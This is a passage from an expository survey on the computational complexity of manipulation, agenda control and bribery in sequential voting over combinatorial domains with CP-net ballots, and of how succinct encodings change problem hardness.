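- Voter 3 ranks them court only, neither, pool only, both.

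If everyone votes honestly, the pool passes by two votes to one. Voters 2 and 3 then reject the court, so the town builds only the pool. If voter 1 votes against the pool, it fails, and all three then support the court. Voter 1 prefers this result, despite wanting the pool whether or not the court is built.

Voter 1's CP-net leaves "pool only" and "court only" incomparable, so the net alone does not determine whether this lie helps voter 1. The same lie would hurt a voter with the same net who cared more about the pool than the court.

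A voter's CP-net never contains enough information to show that lying would benefit them. At the first issue where a lie changes the result, all earlier results are the same, so the other voters vote as before, and the lie can only have replaced the value the manipulator prefers with the other one. One ranking that satisfies the manipulator's CP-net is lexicographic in the voting order. It puts the honest result higher, since the earliest difference decides which outcome ranks higher. A voter whose true ranking is lexicographic in the voting order therefore never gains by lying.

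A program might instead check whether some voter with this net could benefit from lying. This is possible exactly when the result of voting honestly does not dominate the result of lying, so the check involves a dominance test. One example starts with the 16-issue ballot built from a logical formula, on which the target dominates the starting candidate exactly when the formula is satisfiable. It adds a new issue at the front, on which this voter wants yes, and two other voters who disagree with each other about that issue. If the new issue passes, both of them want the target's values on everything else. If it fails, both want the starting candidate's values.

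The manipulator can change only the first result. An honest vote leads to the target and a lie leads to the starting candidate, so the lie could benefit the manipulator exactly when the formula is not satisfiable. Deciding whether a lie could benefit the manipulator is therefore co-NP-hard, even with three voters.

Knowing the manipulator's full ranking makes each comparison easy, but there may still be too many possible results to check. Suppose the issues are the variables of a formula, then its clauses, then a final issue z. Two voters disagree on every variable, so the manipulator decides each one. Both want a clause issue to pass exactly when the variables make the clause true, and both want z to pass exactly when all the clause issues have passed. (With many clauses, a chain of extra issues can collect the results, so that no issue has more than three parents.)

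The manipulator has unconditional preferences and cares most about z, then about the variables, where they prefer values that make the first clause false. If they vote honestly, they therefore lose z, and lying helps exactly when some other choice of values makes the whole formula true. This makes the problem NP-complete, although it is easy to check whether the manipulator can make any one named candidate win. With few candidates, the manipulator can run that check for each of them, but here there are 2^m.

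### Rules that reward honesty

A rule is strategy-proof if no voter can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Suppose every voter's ranking is lexicographic in the voting order, voters can put any value of an issue first, and every candidate wins in at least one election. Xia showed that the strategy-proof rules are then exactly those that decide the issues in turn by a strategy-proof vote on each. The rule for an issue may depend on earlier results. For example, the town could require a two-thirds majority for the court if it has already approved the pool.

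Sequential majority belongs to this family, which is consistent with the argument about the first changed issue. Xia also proved that the characterisation holds only for lexicographic rankings. If even one voter may have a different kind of ranking, some rule in the family lets a voter gain by misreporting their preferences.

Sequential majority is also strategy-proof if all voters' preferences are unconditional, because a lie on one issue then cannot change anyone's vote on another. In the example with three residents, voter 1's preferences are unconditional, but the other two vote on the court based on the result for the pool. This profile is O-legal but can still be manipulated, so O-legality alone does not make sequential majority strategy-proof.

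### When everyone votes strategically

Xia, Conitzer and Lang also ask what happens if all voters know each other's rankings and plan ahead. On the last issue only two candidates remain, and each voter votes for the one they prefer. On the issue before it, everyone can predict which candidate each value would lead to, so voters again choose between two candidates. Working backwards to the first issue gives one result for any set of full rankings, including those that do not fit the voting order.

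In the example, everyone foresees that approving the pool leads to "pool only" and rejecting it leads to "court only". Voters 1 and 3 prefer "court only", so the town builds only the court.

This reasoning amounts to a knockout tournament among all 2^m candidates. In the first round, each candidate meets the one that differs from it only on the last issue. With 20 issues, the tournament has 1,048,575 contests, while an honest sequential vote has 20. The tournament also compares candidates that differ on many issues, so CP-nets alone do not determine the result.

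Strategic and honest voting give the same result if all rankings are lexicographic in the voting order, or if all preferences are unconditional. If each voter's preference on an issue depends only on later issues, strategic voting gives the result that honest voting would give in the reverse order. In that case each voter's preference on the last issue is the same whatever the earlier results, so the result on that issue is fixed from the start.

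The order in which voters decide the issues can change the winner. Xia and colleagues construct elections with two issues, which have two possible orders, and with three issues, which have six, where each order produces a different winner. For four or more issues, they prove that there are elections in which every candidate wins under some order.

The winner can also be very unpopular, because it only has to beat one rival in each of the m rounds, and those rivals may be nearly as unpopular. The table shows the worst cases for 20 issues (1,048,576 candidates) and enough voters, measured by how many candidates the most satisfied voter ranks below the winner.

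| Preferences | Honest voting | Strategic voting |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | not defined | 11 |
| O-legal | between 1,023 and 2,047 | between 11 and 14 |
| Unconditional | between 1,023 and 2,047 | between 1,023 and 2,047 |
| Lexicographic in O | 786,432 | 786,432 |

In the worst unrestricted election, which needs 801 voters, everyone prefers 1,048,366 other candidates to the winner. However, at least one voter always prefers the winner to at least 11 of its rivals, because a majority prefers it to its rival in each of the 20 rounds, and so the average voter prefers it to more than ten of them.

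Choosing the voting order at random does not avoid the problem. Xia and colleagues describe an election with about two million voters in which the same candidate wins under every order, even though every voter ranks it among the bottom 22.

Such extreme cases need carefully constructed rankings, and the model assumes that each voter knows how every other voter ranks about a million candidates. In 2011, Xia listed several questions that this work left open, including how strategic voters behave without this information, how to define strategic voting when issues have more than two values, and whether other restrictions on preferences would avoid the bad results.

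### Choosing the order of the issues

The chair gains power over honest voters when their CP-nets fit no common order. Conitzer, Lang and Xia, in *How Hard Is It to Control Sequential Elections Via the Agenda?*, give an example with three groups of ten voters:

- The first group ranks the options pool only, court only, neither, both.
- The second group ranks them court only, pool only, neither, both.
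- The third group ranks them both, pool only, court only, neither.

Suppose people vote optimistically, as if later votes will go their way. If the pool comes first, the first and third groups approve it, and the first two groups then reject the court. If the court comes first, it passes and the pool fails. A chair who prefers one facility can therefore get it approved by putting it first.

A CP-net does not specify how a person votes on an issue while its parents, the issues on which that preference depends, are still undecided. Conitzer and colleagues therefore use conditional behaviour nets, whose rows mark each parent as yes, no or undecided, so an issue with k parents has 3^k rows. The chair knows every voter's net and looks for a voting order that leads to the result the chair wants.

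Deciding whether some voting order elects a given candidate is NP-complete, and so is deciding whether some order produces a given result on a single issue. The proof reduces from the problem of finding a round trip that visits every point of a graph exactly once, where each point has at most three links. Each link becomes an issue, and voters approve a link only if it starts at a fixed point or extends the path approved so far. Further issues pass only if exactly two links at each point have passed. The chair can get every issue approved exactly when some order of the votes traces a round trip. No issue has more than five parents, so no table has more than 243 rows.

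Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an order whose outcome is close to the target whenever some order achieves the target exactly. Conitzer and colleagues show this by adding many extra issues that pass only if the round trip is complete, so an order that doesn't complete it gets nearly every issue wrong.

Preventing a given candidate from winning is NP-complete too, but easy if all voters' nets have the same graph. The chair then needs only one issue on which a majority would vote against the candidate's value after a suitable set of its parent issues has been decided. The number of such sets is at most the size of the issue's preference table.

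Finding a voting order that elects a given candidate is easy if the voters' CP-nets share a graph and no issue has more than one parent. The chair's goal then only restricts whether each issue comes before or after its parent, and a program can quickly check whether one order meets all these restrictions. If preferences are unconditional, the chair cannot influence the result.

Conitzer and colleagues count the hardness in favour of sequential voting, but stress that it is a worst-case result. It also does very little to protect small elections. To elect a given candidate, the chair does not need to try every order, because the later votes depend only on which issues have already received the candidate's values, not on their order.

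A program can go through the sets of decided issues, starting with the empty set, and record which sets the chair can reach. Ten issues can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, but this method needs at most 5,120 majority counts. With 20 issues it needs about 10 million, which is easy for a computer, and with 40 issues about 22 trillion. If the input listed each voter's behaviour in every situation, the method would run in polynomial time, so the problem has inflated hardness.

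## Bribing voters to change their cp-statements

When voters express their preferences as CP-nets, a briber can pay them to change individual cp-statements, for instance from "with vegetable soup, red > white" to "with vegetable soup, white > red". Mattei and colleagues introduced this model in 2012 with three ways of pricing a change. *Bribery in voting with CP-nets* (Mattei, Pini and colleagues, 2013) extended it to five.

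Honest campaigners can use the same calculation, as Dorn and Krüger point out. Someone advertising white wine tries to change what people drink with their soup, and doesn't need to know how they rank whole dinners. Campaigners would like the cheapest plan to be easy to compute, but an election office would like it to be hard for bribers.

### Five ways to price a change

The briber knows every voter's CP-net, has a budget, and wants a candidate p to win or tie for first place. All nets are acyclic and compact. Suppose the briber wants the voter from the three-issue dinner example to like candidate 6 (fish with vegetable soup and white wine) best. This voter prefers a meat main, and red wine with vegetable soup, so the briber has to change two statements. The soup statement can stay, because the voter already prefers vegetable soup with a fish main.

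| Scheme | What the briber pays for | Cost here |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | One unit per voter, however many statements change | 1 |
| Flip | One unit per changed statement | 2 |
| Level | More for issues nearer the top of the dependency graph | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| Any | A separate price for each issue | The voter's prices for main course and wine |
| Distance | One unit for each candidate the voter ranked above the new favourite | 5 |

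Under Level, a change at the deepest level of the net costs one unit, a change one level up costs two, and so on. Distance needs a full ranking, so each voter also gives an order of importance over the issues. Candidate 6 in the dinner ranking has the binary number 101. Each 1 marks a statement that has to change, and the price is the number's value, 5. Distance is therefore a special case of Any when the aim is to change a voter's favourite, with prices of 4, 2 and 1 for the three issues. Each voter can also have a personal factor that multiplies the total price.

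The model also limits which statements the briber may change. A briber restricted to independent issues, meaning those without parents, can change only the main course here, and changing it makes candidate 5 the voter's favourite. A briber restricted to dependent issues can change the soup and the wine, so the new favourite always has a meat main. In a net without arrows, this second briber can change nothing.

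### Results for electing a named candidate

The table combines the results of Mattei and colleagues with those of Dorn and Krüger. The entries for k-approval assume that k is a power of two and that all voters share one order of importance.

| Voters and rule | Equal | Flip | Level | Any | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted, sequential majority | NP-complete | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | open |
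| Unweighted, plurality, veto or k-approval | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Weighted, sequential majority | NP-complete | depends on voters' factors | depends on voters' factors | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Weighted, plurality, veto or k-approval | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

The unweighted results hold whichever statements the briber may change. For the last row, Dorn and Krüger's proofs for plurality and k-approval cover both a briber who can change only statements on independent issues and one who can change only statements on dependent issues. Their proofs for veto cover only a briber restricted to dependent issues.

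For p to win under sequential majority, each issue must be decided in favor of p's value, so the briber knows in advance which row of each table will count. Under Flip, Level and Any, the briber takes each issue separately and buys the cheapest changes until p's value has a majority.

Under Equal, the briber can't treat each issue separately, because one payment covers all the changes to a voter's cp-statements. Suppose five voters with unconditional preferences decide on a pool, a court and a library, and the briber wants all three. Voter 1 wants only the pool, voter 2 only the court, voters 3 and 5 only the library, and voter 4 the pool and the court. Each facility has two votes and needs one more. Under Flip this costs three units. Under Equal, one bribe is not enough because nobody opposes all three. Two are enough, since voter 1 can add votes for the court and the library and voter 2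 can add one for the pool. In general, the briber has to find a small group of voters who together can supply the missing votes on every issue. Mattei and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete by a reduction from optimal lobbying, in which a lobbyist must choose k voters whose ballots to rewrite so that every referendum goes the lobbyist's way. Computer scientists don't expect a fast method for optimal lobbying even when k is small.

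Distance pricing causes a different difficulty, because the price of one change can depend on another. Suppose the briber gets the dinner voter to prefer white wine with vegetable soup. This costs nothing, because the voter's favourite dinner has fish soup and doesn't change. But if the briber also gets the voter to prefer vegetable soup with meat, the wine change moves the favourite from candidate 3 to candidate 4 and costs one unit. The briber therefore can't price each issue separately. Dorn and Krüger left this case open.

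Sequential voting is also harder to bribe than plurality under another compact format, soft constraints. In Pini, Rossi and Venable's *Bribery in Voting With Soft Constraints*, voters attach scores or penalties to values and pairs of values, and rank whole candidates by their worst score or total penalty. When each voter's constraints form a tree, bribery is NP-complete under most of the paper's pricing schemes if the group decides issue by issue, but can be solved in polynomial time under plurality.

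### Plurality bribery as a flow of votes

Under plurality, moving a rival's supporter to a third candidate can be cheaper than moving them to p. If a rival has three votes, p has two and every other candidate has at most one, moving one of the rival's votes to a third candidate ties p for first. The briber therefore has to decide where every vote goes, and these decisions interact because no other candidate may end up with more votes than p.

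Faliszewski solved such problems for ordinary lists of candidates by treating votes as a flow through a network. Mattei and colleagues adapted the method to CP-nets, and Dorn and Krüger extended it to Any pricing. The program tries every winning score r from 1 to n and keeps the cheapest result. For each r, every voter sends one unit to one candidate, along a link whose cost is the price of making that candidate the voter's favourite. The network lets exactly r units pass through p and at most r through each other candidate. A standard algorithm finds the cheapest way to send all n units, and because every capacity is a whole number, no vote needs to be split.

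With 100 voters and 40 issues, a network linking each voter to every candidate would have about 110 trillion links, which is far too many. It is enough to link each voter to their n cheapest candidates and p. If a plan moves a voter to any other candidate, at least one of that voter's n cheapest candidates has no votes, because the other n − 1 voters can support at most n − 1 of them. Moving the voter there instead costs no more and does not push any candidate above r votes. In the example, this leaves at most 101 links per voter, or 10,100 in all.

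### Listing the cheapest candidates

The program still has to find the n cheapest candidates among 2^m. Mattei and colleagues conjectured in 2012 that bribery under Level pricing is hard when the briber may change dependent issues, but Dorn and Krüger showed that it is easy. Each candidate corresponds to the set of issues on which the voter's statements have to change, so the task is to list the n cheapest subsets of the m issues.

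Their algorithm sorts the issues by price and adds them one at a time. It keeps a sorted list of the K cheapest subsets so far, makes a copy with the new issue added to every subset, and merges the two lists, keeping only the first K entries. Suppose there are four voters, and one of them charges 2 for the pool, 3 for the court and 4 for the library:

| Issues considered | Four cheapest subsets, with their prices |
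|---|---|
| None | nothing 0 |
| Pool | nothing 0, pool 2 |
| Pool, court | nothing 0, pool 2, court 3, pool and court 5 |
| All three | nothing 0, pool 2, court 3, library 4 |

In the last step, "library" replaces "pool and court". The algorithm never needs a subset it has dropped, because the K subsets it kept cost no more, and adding the same issue to all of them doesn't change that. For 100 voters and 40 issues, the running time is at most about 164,000 steps per voter, up to a constant factor. Dorn and Krüger note that a general procedure Lawler published in 1972 would also have worked, but that its relevance is easy to miss.

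Under veto, if there are fewer voters than candidates, at least one candidate has no vetoes, so p can win only by having none either. On each ballot that vetoes p, the briber therefore makes the cheapest change that removes that veto. Otherwise, the number of candidates, 2^m, is at most the number of voters, n, so a network that includes every candidate still has polynomial size.

### Weighted voters and the knapsack step

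In a sequential vote with weighted voters, the briber needs more than half of the total weight on each issue. Under Flip pricing with the same factor for everyone, every change costs one unit, so the briber buys the heaviest opponents first. Under Level pricing, buying the heaviest opponents first can cost more than necessary.

Suppose the total weight is 21 and the pool's supporters have weight 6. Voter A opposes the pool with weight 7 and charges 3 units, because the pool is at the top of A's three-level net. Voters B and C also oppose it, with weight 4 each, and charge 1 unit each because their nets have no arrows. For the pool to win, the remaining opponents can have a total weight of at most 10. Bribing A is enough but costs 3 units, while bribing B and C costs 2 and leaves opponents of weight 7.

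Choosing which opponents not to bribe is a knapsack problem. To save the most money, the briber leaves unbribed the group with the highest total price whose total weight stays within a limit. A standard method fills in a table with a row for each opponent and a column for each possible total price. Each entry is the smallest total weight of any group of opponents up to that row whose prices add up to that column's total.

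This method is fast only if the table has few columns. A net has at most m levels, so under Level pricing with equal factors each change costs at most m units, and one change for each of n voters costs at most n × m units. Every net has at least m statements, so the table has at most one more column than the input has statements. Filling in all m tables, one per issue, takes about n²m² steps, or 16 million for 100 voters and 40 issues.

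This bound no longer holds with individual factors. A factor of a billion takes only 30 binary digits to write, but the table would then need at least a billion columns, and the problem becomes NP-complete. Faliszewski and colleagues found the same distinction for plurality with explicit ballots. They showed that bribing weighted voters with prices is NP-complete even with only two candidates, but can be solved in polynomial time if either the prices or the weights are written in unary, as a row of tally marks.

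Bribery under weighted plurality on CP-nets can be hard even with an unlimited budget. We can illustrate Dorn and Krüger's proof with the pool and the court. A voter of weight 5 wants both facilities, and so does the briber. Six other voters, with weights 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1, reject the pool in any case and want the court only if there is no pool. A briber restricted to dependent issues can change these voters' view of the court but not of the pool, and so can only move them from "court only" to "neither". "Both" ties for first place only if the briber splits their total weight of 10 into two equal halves. This is easy here, with 3 + 2 on one side, but for long lists of numbers it is the same NP-complete splitting problem that can make weighted manipulation hard.

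The difficulty in this election comes from the weights and the ban on moving votes directly to p, not from the compact encoding, since there are only four candidates. Faliszewski and colleagues had found the same difficulty in negative bribery, where the briber avoids suspicion by never paying anyone to vote for p. For CP-nets, Dorn and Krüger show that negative bribery falls into the same complexity classes as ordinary bribery when voters are unweighted, and is NP-complete in every weighted case.

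If the briber may change all statements, bribery under weighted plurality is hard when voters have individual factors, because the proof by Faliszewski and colleagues needs only two candidates, which a single issue provides. The problem is easy if all factors are the same and pricing is Equal. The briber can then make any voter vote for p for one unit, so the polynomial method for weighted voters without prices applies, and candidates with no votes can be ignored.

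### Why k-approval becomes easy

The table lists k-approval bribery as solvable in polynomial time for unweighted voters when k is a power of two. The problem's complexity with explicit ballots is less clear. Mattei and colleagues call it NP-complete for k of 3 or more, while Dorn and Krüger call it polynomial, and both cite Faliszewski and colleagues.

That paper contains two relevant theorems, but neither settles the question. One gives a polynomial-time algorithm for k-approval and similar rules with a fixed number of candidates. The algorithm tries every way of moving voters between the possible rankings. With four candidates there are 24 rankings, and for ten voters the bound on the number of plans is 11^48, or about 10^50. The other theorem proves that the problem is NP-complete for approval voting, where each voter may approve any number of candidates.

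*The Complexity of Manipulating k-Approval Elections* (Lin, 2010) covers the missing case, in which k is fixed and the number of candidates can grow. Bribery can then be solved in polynomial time for k = 1 and k = 2 and is NP-complete for every k ≥ 3. Mattei and colleagues are therefore right about elections with many candidates, the relevant comparison here, although the paper they cite does not prove their claim. Dorn and Krüger's statement is correct only for a fixed number of candidates.

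Lin's proof starts from the problem of covering a set exactly with given triples. Suppose there are six candidates, a to f, besides the briber's candidate p, and four voters approve the triples abc, bcd, cde and def. Further voters, each approving at most two of the six, bring each of the six to five approvals. The briber can pay two voters, which raises p from two approvals to at most four, so each of the six must lose one. Two bribes can take an approval from each of the six only if the bribed voters approve triples that do not overlap. The only such pair is abc and def. With many triples, deciding whether some of them cover everything without overlap is NP-complete.

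The proof depends on triples that partly overlap, such as abc and cde. CP-nets with a shared order of importance rule out such overlaps when k is a power of two, because any two voters' top k candidates are then either the same group or have none in common. With four issues and k = 4, a voter with an explicit ballot can approve any of 1,820 groups of four candidates, but a voter with a CP-net can approve only one of four groups. With 20 issues and the same k, the numbers are about 5 × 10^22 and 262,144. The election becomes a plurality vote on the groups, and the flow method solves it.

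Compact ballots hide the hardness of the problem, which is easy here because voters cannot submit the ballots that made it hard. For example, a voter who sincerely approves of four candidates from different blocks cannot say so. The voting rule is the same and the compact ballots are short, so a long input does not explain the change. Restricting the ballots also removes the difficulty of detailed pricing. *Swap Bribery* proves that bribery is NP-complete for every fixed k of 3 or more when the briber pays for each exchange of neighbouring candidates in an explicit ranking, even if each exchange costs 0, 1 or 2. With blocks, bribery is polynomial under Any pricing.

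The blocks are more complicated for other values of k. With k = 3 and a shared order, each voter still approves candidates from a single group of four, but voters can leave out different ones, so two voters can agree on two candidates and differ on the third. If k can be any number and voters have different orders, even finding the winner is NP-hard.

### Keeping a candidate from winning

A briber may only want to stop a candidate h from winning, and then need not choose the new winner in advance. Dorn and colleagues give an example in which three friends choose a meal by plurality. Alice's favourite is fish with rice and wine. Bob and Charlie both like fish with chips and beer best, so that meal wins. If the briber pays Bob to prefer rice to chips, Bob's drink changes too, because he wants wine with fish and rice. Alice and Bob then both vote for fish with rice and wine, which wins. This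 bribe costs one unit under Flip and two under Level or Distance.

This version of the problem also measures how secure a result is. The margin of victory is the smallest number of ballots that someone would have to alter to change the winner, and officials who audit electronic elections use it to decide how many paper records to check.

With explicit ballots, stopping a candidate h from winning is usually no harder than electing one. Lin gives a simple method for k-approval. For each rival, the briber first pays voters who approve h but not the rival, since each of these bribes closes the gap by two points, and then voters whose bribes close it by one. The bribery succeeds if some rival overtakes h within the budget. More generally, a program that solves the problem of electing a named candidate can also solve the problem of stopping h if it runs once for each rival. With 40 binary issues,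 however, this takes about 1.1 trillion runs.

Dorn and colleagues prove that under plurality there is often no fast way round this. The table compares the two problems for unweighted voters, with individual factors allowed:

| Rule and permitted changes | Electing a named candidate | Stopping a named candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential majority | NP-complete under Equal, open under Distance, otherwise polynomial | polynomial |
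| Plurality, independent or dependent issues only | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Plurality, all issues | polynomial | polynomial under Equal, otherwise NP-complete |
| Veto | polynomial | polynomial |

When the briber wants to stop a candidate from winning, the results for k-approval match those for plurality if k is small, or if k is a power of two and the voters share an order of importance. When the briber wants a candidate to win, a match is known only when k is a power of two and the voters share such an order.

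The hardness proof uses a version of satisfiability in which each clause has three variables and needs at least one true and one false literal. Each variable becomes an issue. For each clause there are six voters, one for each way of satisfying it. These voters have fixed preferences on the three issues in their clause, and the briber can change their preferences on all the others. There are also c − 1 voters, where c is the number of clauses, who support h, a candidate that violates some clause. Their price exceeds the budget.

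A rival needs c votes to beat h, where c is the number of clauses. Each clause has six voters who disagree with one another on its three issues, so a rival can get at most one of their votes, and only if its values satisfy the clause. Some rival can therefore beat h exactly when the whole formula is satisfiable. A formula with 20 variables and 50 clauses gives an election with 349 voters.

When the briber may change only independent issues, the proof adds an extra issue on which every voter wants yes. Each voter's three clause issues depend on it, so the briber cannot change them directly. Flipping the extra issue reverses all three values, but they still include both a true and a false literal. The proof therefore uses the version of satisfiability that requires both in every clause.

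The proof also shows why the usual pattern reverses. Naming the new winner fixes a truth value for every variable, so a program only has to check the clauses. If any rival may win, the program also has to find the truth values. With explicit rankings, it could try every rival in time polynomial in the length of the input, so the compact encoding inflates the hardness here.

Under sequential majority, as usual, defeating h is easier than electing p, because h loses as soon as it loses one issue. The briber finds the cheapest way to turn each issue against h, then picks the cheapest issue. Electing p requires winning every issue, which makes choosing the voters to bribe hard under Equal pricing. Defeating h is even easier under veto, because one veto is enough when there are fewer voters than candidates. With ten issues and 20 voters, for example, the briber has to pay at most one voter.

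The hardness for plurality depends on the pricing. If all voters have the same factor and the briber may change any issue, stopping h is polynomial under Flip, Level and Distance too. The briber can move any one of h's supporters to another candidate for one unit, and never gains by paying a voter more. Under Flip, one-unit changes can reach at most n × m new candidates, or 4,000 for 100 voters and 40 issues, so a program can check each of them. The hardness proof rules out this shortcut by making h's supporters too expensive to bribe.

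The margin of victory under plurality also remains easy to compute. It is the smallest number of ballots that must be altered to change the winner, which equals the cost of bribery under Equal pricing when any issue can be changed. A program only needs to consider candidates who already have votes, plus the opposite of h, because moving a vote to any other candidate costs just as much.

With weighted voters, Dorn and colleagues find that bribing voters to stop a candidate from winning is NP-complete for all but one combination of voting rule, pricing scheme and permitted changes. The exception is veto with Distance pricing when the briber may change only dependent issues. For these issues, different cp-statements determine a voter's favourite and worst candidates. The briber can therefore change which candidate a voter vetoes for free, because Distance pricing charges only when the favourite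 changes.

### Cases left open

In 2016, Dorn and Krüger listed sequential majority with Distance pricing as an open problem for unweighted voters, in both the ordinary and the negative version. For weighted voters, they did not cover plurality and k-approval when the briber may change every issue, or veto when the briber may change only independent issues. These weighted cases are hard even with a single issue if voters have individual factors, so they remain open only for voters who all have the same factor.

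Dorn and Krüger also asked about k-approval when k is not a power of two. Mattei and colleagues had suggested letting the briber create new dependencies. A campaigner could then persuade a voter who always wants the pool to want it only if the town also builds the court.

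## Whether the difficulty belongs to the election or to the encoding

Deciding whether a majority-optimal candidate exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete on CP-nets and polynomial on explicit lists, even when the voters want the same things. Bribery under k-approval goes the other way, from NP-complete on explicit rankings to polynomial on some CP-nets. It is tempting to conclude that these labels describe notation and not elections:

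1. Computer scientists judge a problem by comparing the number of steps with the length of the input.
2. A compact CP-net is exponentially shorter than a ranking of all the candidates.
3. The same election under the same rule can therefore count as easy with rankings and hard with CP-nets.
4. So the difficulty belongs to the encoding and not to the election.

The definition in step 1 applies only to infinite families of inputs. A single election has no complexity class, because a program could store the answer and output it immediately. A given method still takes some number of steps on that election, and this number need not change when someone encodes the ballots differently.

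A problem can become solvable in polynomial time just because its input is longer. For example, if every satisfiability formula with m variables must be followed by 2^m zeros, trying every choice of truth values takes polynomial time in the length of the input, even though the formulas are no faster to solve. An explicit ranking expanded from a compact CP-net is mostly padding of this kind. With 20 issues, the ranking takes about 19.5 million bits to write down, although 235 bits already determine it.

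Most explicit rankings have no short encoding, though, so the two formats define different families of elections. Step 3 does not account for this, or for the fact that a short input only makes scanning all the candidates slow. Whether a fast method exists depends on the format.

### Graphs described by circuits

Computer scientists studied a similar question about graphs in the 1980s. A Boolean circuit, a network of "and", "or" and "not" gates, can describe a graph with 2^m points by taking the m-bit names of two points and outputting whether a link joins them. In *Succinct representations of graphs* (1983), Galperin and Wigderson found no nontrivial graph problem that could still be solved in polynomial time with such short inputs.

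Even checking whether a graph has any links becomes hard when a circuit encodes the graph. With an explicit list of links, a program only has to check whether the list is empty. But for any formula φ, one can build a circuit that links point 0 to point y exactly when the bits of y, read as truth values, make φ true. The graph then has a link exactly when φ is satisfiable, so checking for links is NP-hard.

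Papadimitriou and Yannakakis showed in 1986 that many NP-complete graph problems become NEXP-complete when the graph is encoded as a small circuit. NEXP is the exponential counterpart of NP, in which proofs of a yes answer may be exponentially long, and it is provably larger than NP. *A Survey of the Complexity of Succinctly Encoded Problems* (2016) sketches the proof. A formula that describes an exponentially long computation is huge but regular, so a small circuit can compute any clause from its number. The usual reductions between NP-complete problems still work because each bit of the new input depends on only a few bits of the old one, so a small circuit can also compute any link of the new graph.

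Later researchers extended these results to many other problems. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (2021), a study in social choice theory, uses circuits to test how much harder a short encoding can make a problem in the worst case. They suit this purpose because they can simulate logical formulas and many other compact formats, though few people would write preferences as circuits.

### Why CP-nets raise the difficulty of only some problems

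A CP-net also describes a graph with 2^m points, whose arrows are the improving flips. The dominance problem is to decide whether a path leads from one point to another. The table compares this problem across encodings. NL, a class inside P, contains the problems that a program can solve with logarithmic memory if it is allowed to guess.

| How the input describes the graph | Is there a path between two points? |
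|---|---|
| Explicit list of links | NL-complete |
| Repeated parts, each described once | P-complete |
| Circuit | PSPACE-complete |
| DNF formula (an "or" of "and" terms) | NL-complete |
| CP-net with cycles, conditions written as formulas | PSPACE-complete |
| Acyclic CP-net, polynomially many paths between issues | NP-complete |
| Acyclic CP-net, at most one parent per issue | linear time |

The second row comes from work by Lengauer and Wagner, cited in *Grammar-Based Graph Compression* (2017). The results for DNF formulas come from *Succinct Encodings of Graph Isomorphism* (Das, Scharpfenecker and Torán, 2015). In both encodings, some problems become harder by less than an exponential, and with DNF formulas some do not become harder.

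Each term of a DNF formula links every point that fits one pattern to every point that fits another. With 30 terms, a path search has to consider only 30 pairs of patterns, however many points the graph has. CP-nets lack this shortcut because a flip must leave all other issues unchanged ("all else equal"), so the search has to keep track of their values. Writing one unconditional cp-statement on 20 issues as a DNF formula would take 524,288 terms, one for each way of fixing the other 19.

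Cyclic CP-nets with formulas show the full exponential rise in difficulty because their flips can simulate any computation that uses a polynomial amount of memory. Acyclic CP-nets with few paths cannot do this because their chains of flips stay short, and a short chain is enough to prove each comparison in a majority vote. With explicit lists, the majority questions need only logarithmic memory, so the full rise would make them PSPACE-complete. On acyclic CP-nets with few paths, they rise only to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

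On an acyclic net, a forward sweep still finds the voter's favourite easily. A ballot consisting of a single logical goal reverses this pattern. Comparing two candidates takes only two evaluations of the formula, but confirming that no candidate is better than a given one is co-NP-complete. The survey describes a similar reversal for sets of numbers. If a circuit describes the set, checking whether it contains a given number is easy, but checking whether it contains any number at all is NP-complete. If the description is a sum such as {0, 3} + {0, 5} + {0, 9}, the set is never empty, but checking whether it contains a given number is NP-complete. Changing the encoding can therefore move the difficulty from one question to another.

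CP-nets can also make a problem easier, which circuits and DNF formulas cannot do. As Das and colleagues note, a DNF formula can list any graph edge by edge, so every hard graph still has an encoding about as long as the original. But acyclic CP-nets cannot encode every set of ballots. Under k-approval, for example, a shared order of importance can rule out the partly overlapping groups of approved candidates that make bribery hard.

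### Which results carry over to other ballots

Lukasiewicz and Malizia give a framework for deciding which results are specific to CP-nets. A representation scheme consists of a way to write down a voter's preferences and a procedure that decides from the written ballot whether the voter prefers one given candidate to another. Scheme B is at least as expressive and succinct as scheme A if a polynomial-time program can translate every A ballot into a B ballot that gives the same answer for every pair of candidates.

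If A ballots can be translated quickly into B ballots and voting with A ballots is hard, then voting with B ballots is hard too, because any fast method for B would also work on the translated A ballots. Lang had defined succinctness by requiring only that the translated ballot be short. That is not enough to transfer hardness, since a short translation may still take exponential time to find.

Most upper bounds carry over to other encodings under a different condition, that every preference has a short proof a program can check quickly. Lukasiewicz and Malizia call such formats NP-representations. Their proofs that the majority questions lie in co-NP, Σ₂ᵖ and Π₂ᵖ use no other property of CP-nets.

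| Ballot format | Does the hardness of CP-nets carry over? | Do the upper bounds carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Acyclic nets with formulas, few paths | Yes | Yes |
| Nets with formulas and cycles | Yes | Not unless NP = PSPACE |
| Lexicographic trees | No, because they rank every pair | Yes |
| Explicit lists of pairs | No, because the translation is exponentially long | Yes |

Lexicographic trees need separate hardness proofs because a completed ballot contains preferences that the CP-net left open. Some upper bounds are also lower for these trees. For example, a program can compare two candidates on such a ballot in polynomial time, so the upper bound for checking a majority optimum falls from Π₂ᵖ to co-NP.

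Inflated hardness arises in the last row of the table. Explicit lists can express everything that an acyclic CP-net can, but not as compactly, so CP-net hardness does not carry over to them. It does carry over to any format into which a program can quickly translate CP-nets without changing the preferences, so a richer compact ballot cannot remove the difficulty.

### Who has to write the list

One reply to the four-step argument is that the explicit version is irrelevant because nobody could submit a full ranking. Lukasiewicz and Malizia consider explicit lists reasonable for elections with a few human candidates but not when candidates are combinations of values. Lang likewise thinks it unreasonable to ask voters to rank every combination. On this view, the difficulty with compact ballots is the one that matters in practice.

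This is right about voters, but a computer can produce the list from the ballots, or go through the candidates without storing them. Suppose 100 voters submit CP-nets with orders of importance, and a program tests every candidate against every ballot to find the k-approval winner. Each test takes at most m lookups. At a billion lookups a second, the times are:

| Issues | Candidates | Time |
|---|---|---|
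| 10 | 1,024 | 0.001 seconds |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 2 seconds |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 54 minutes |
| 40 | 1.10 trillion | 51 days |
| 50 | 1.13 quadrillion | 178 years |

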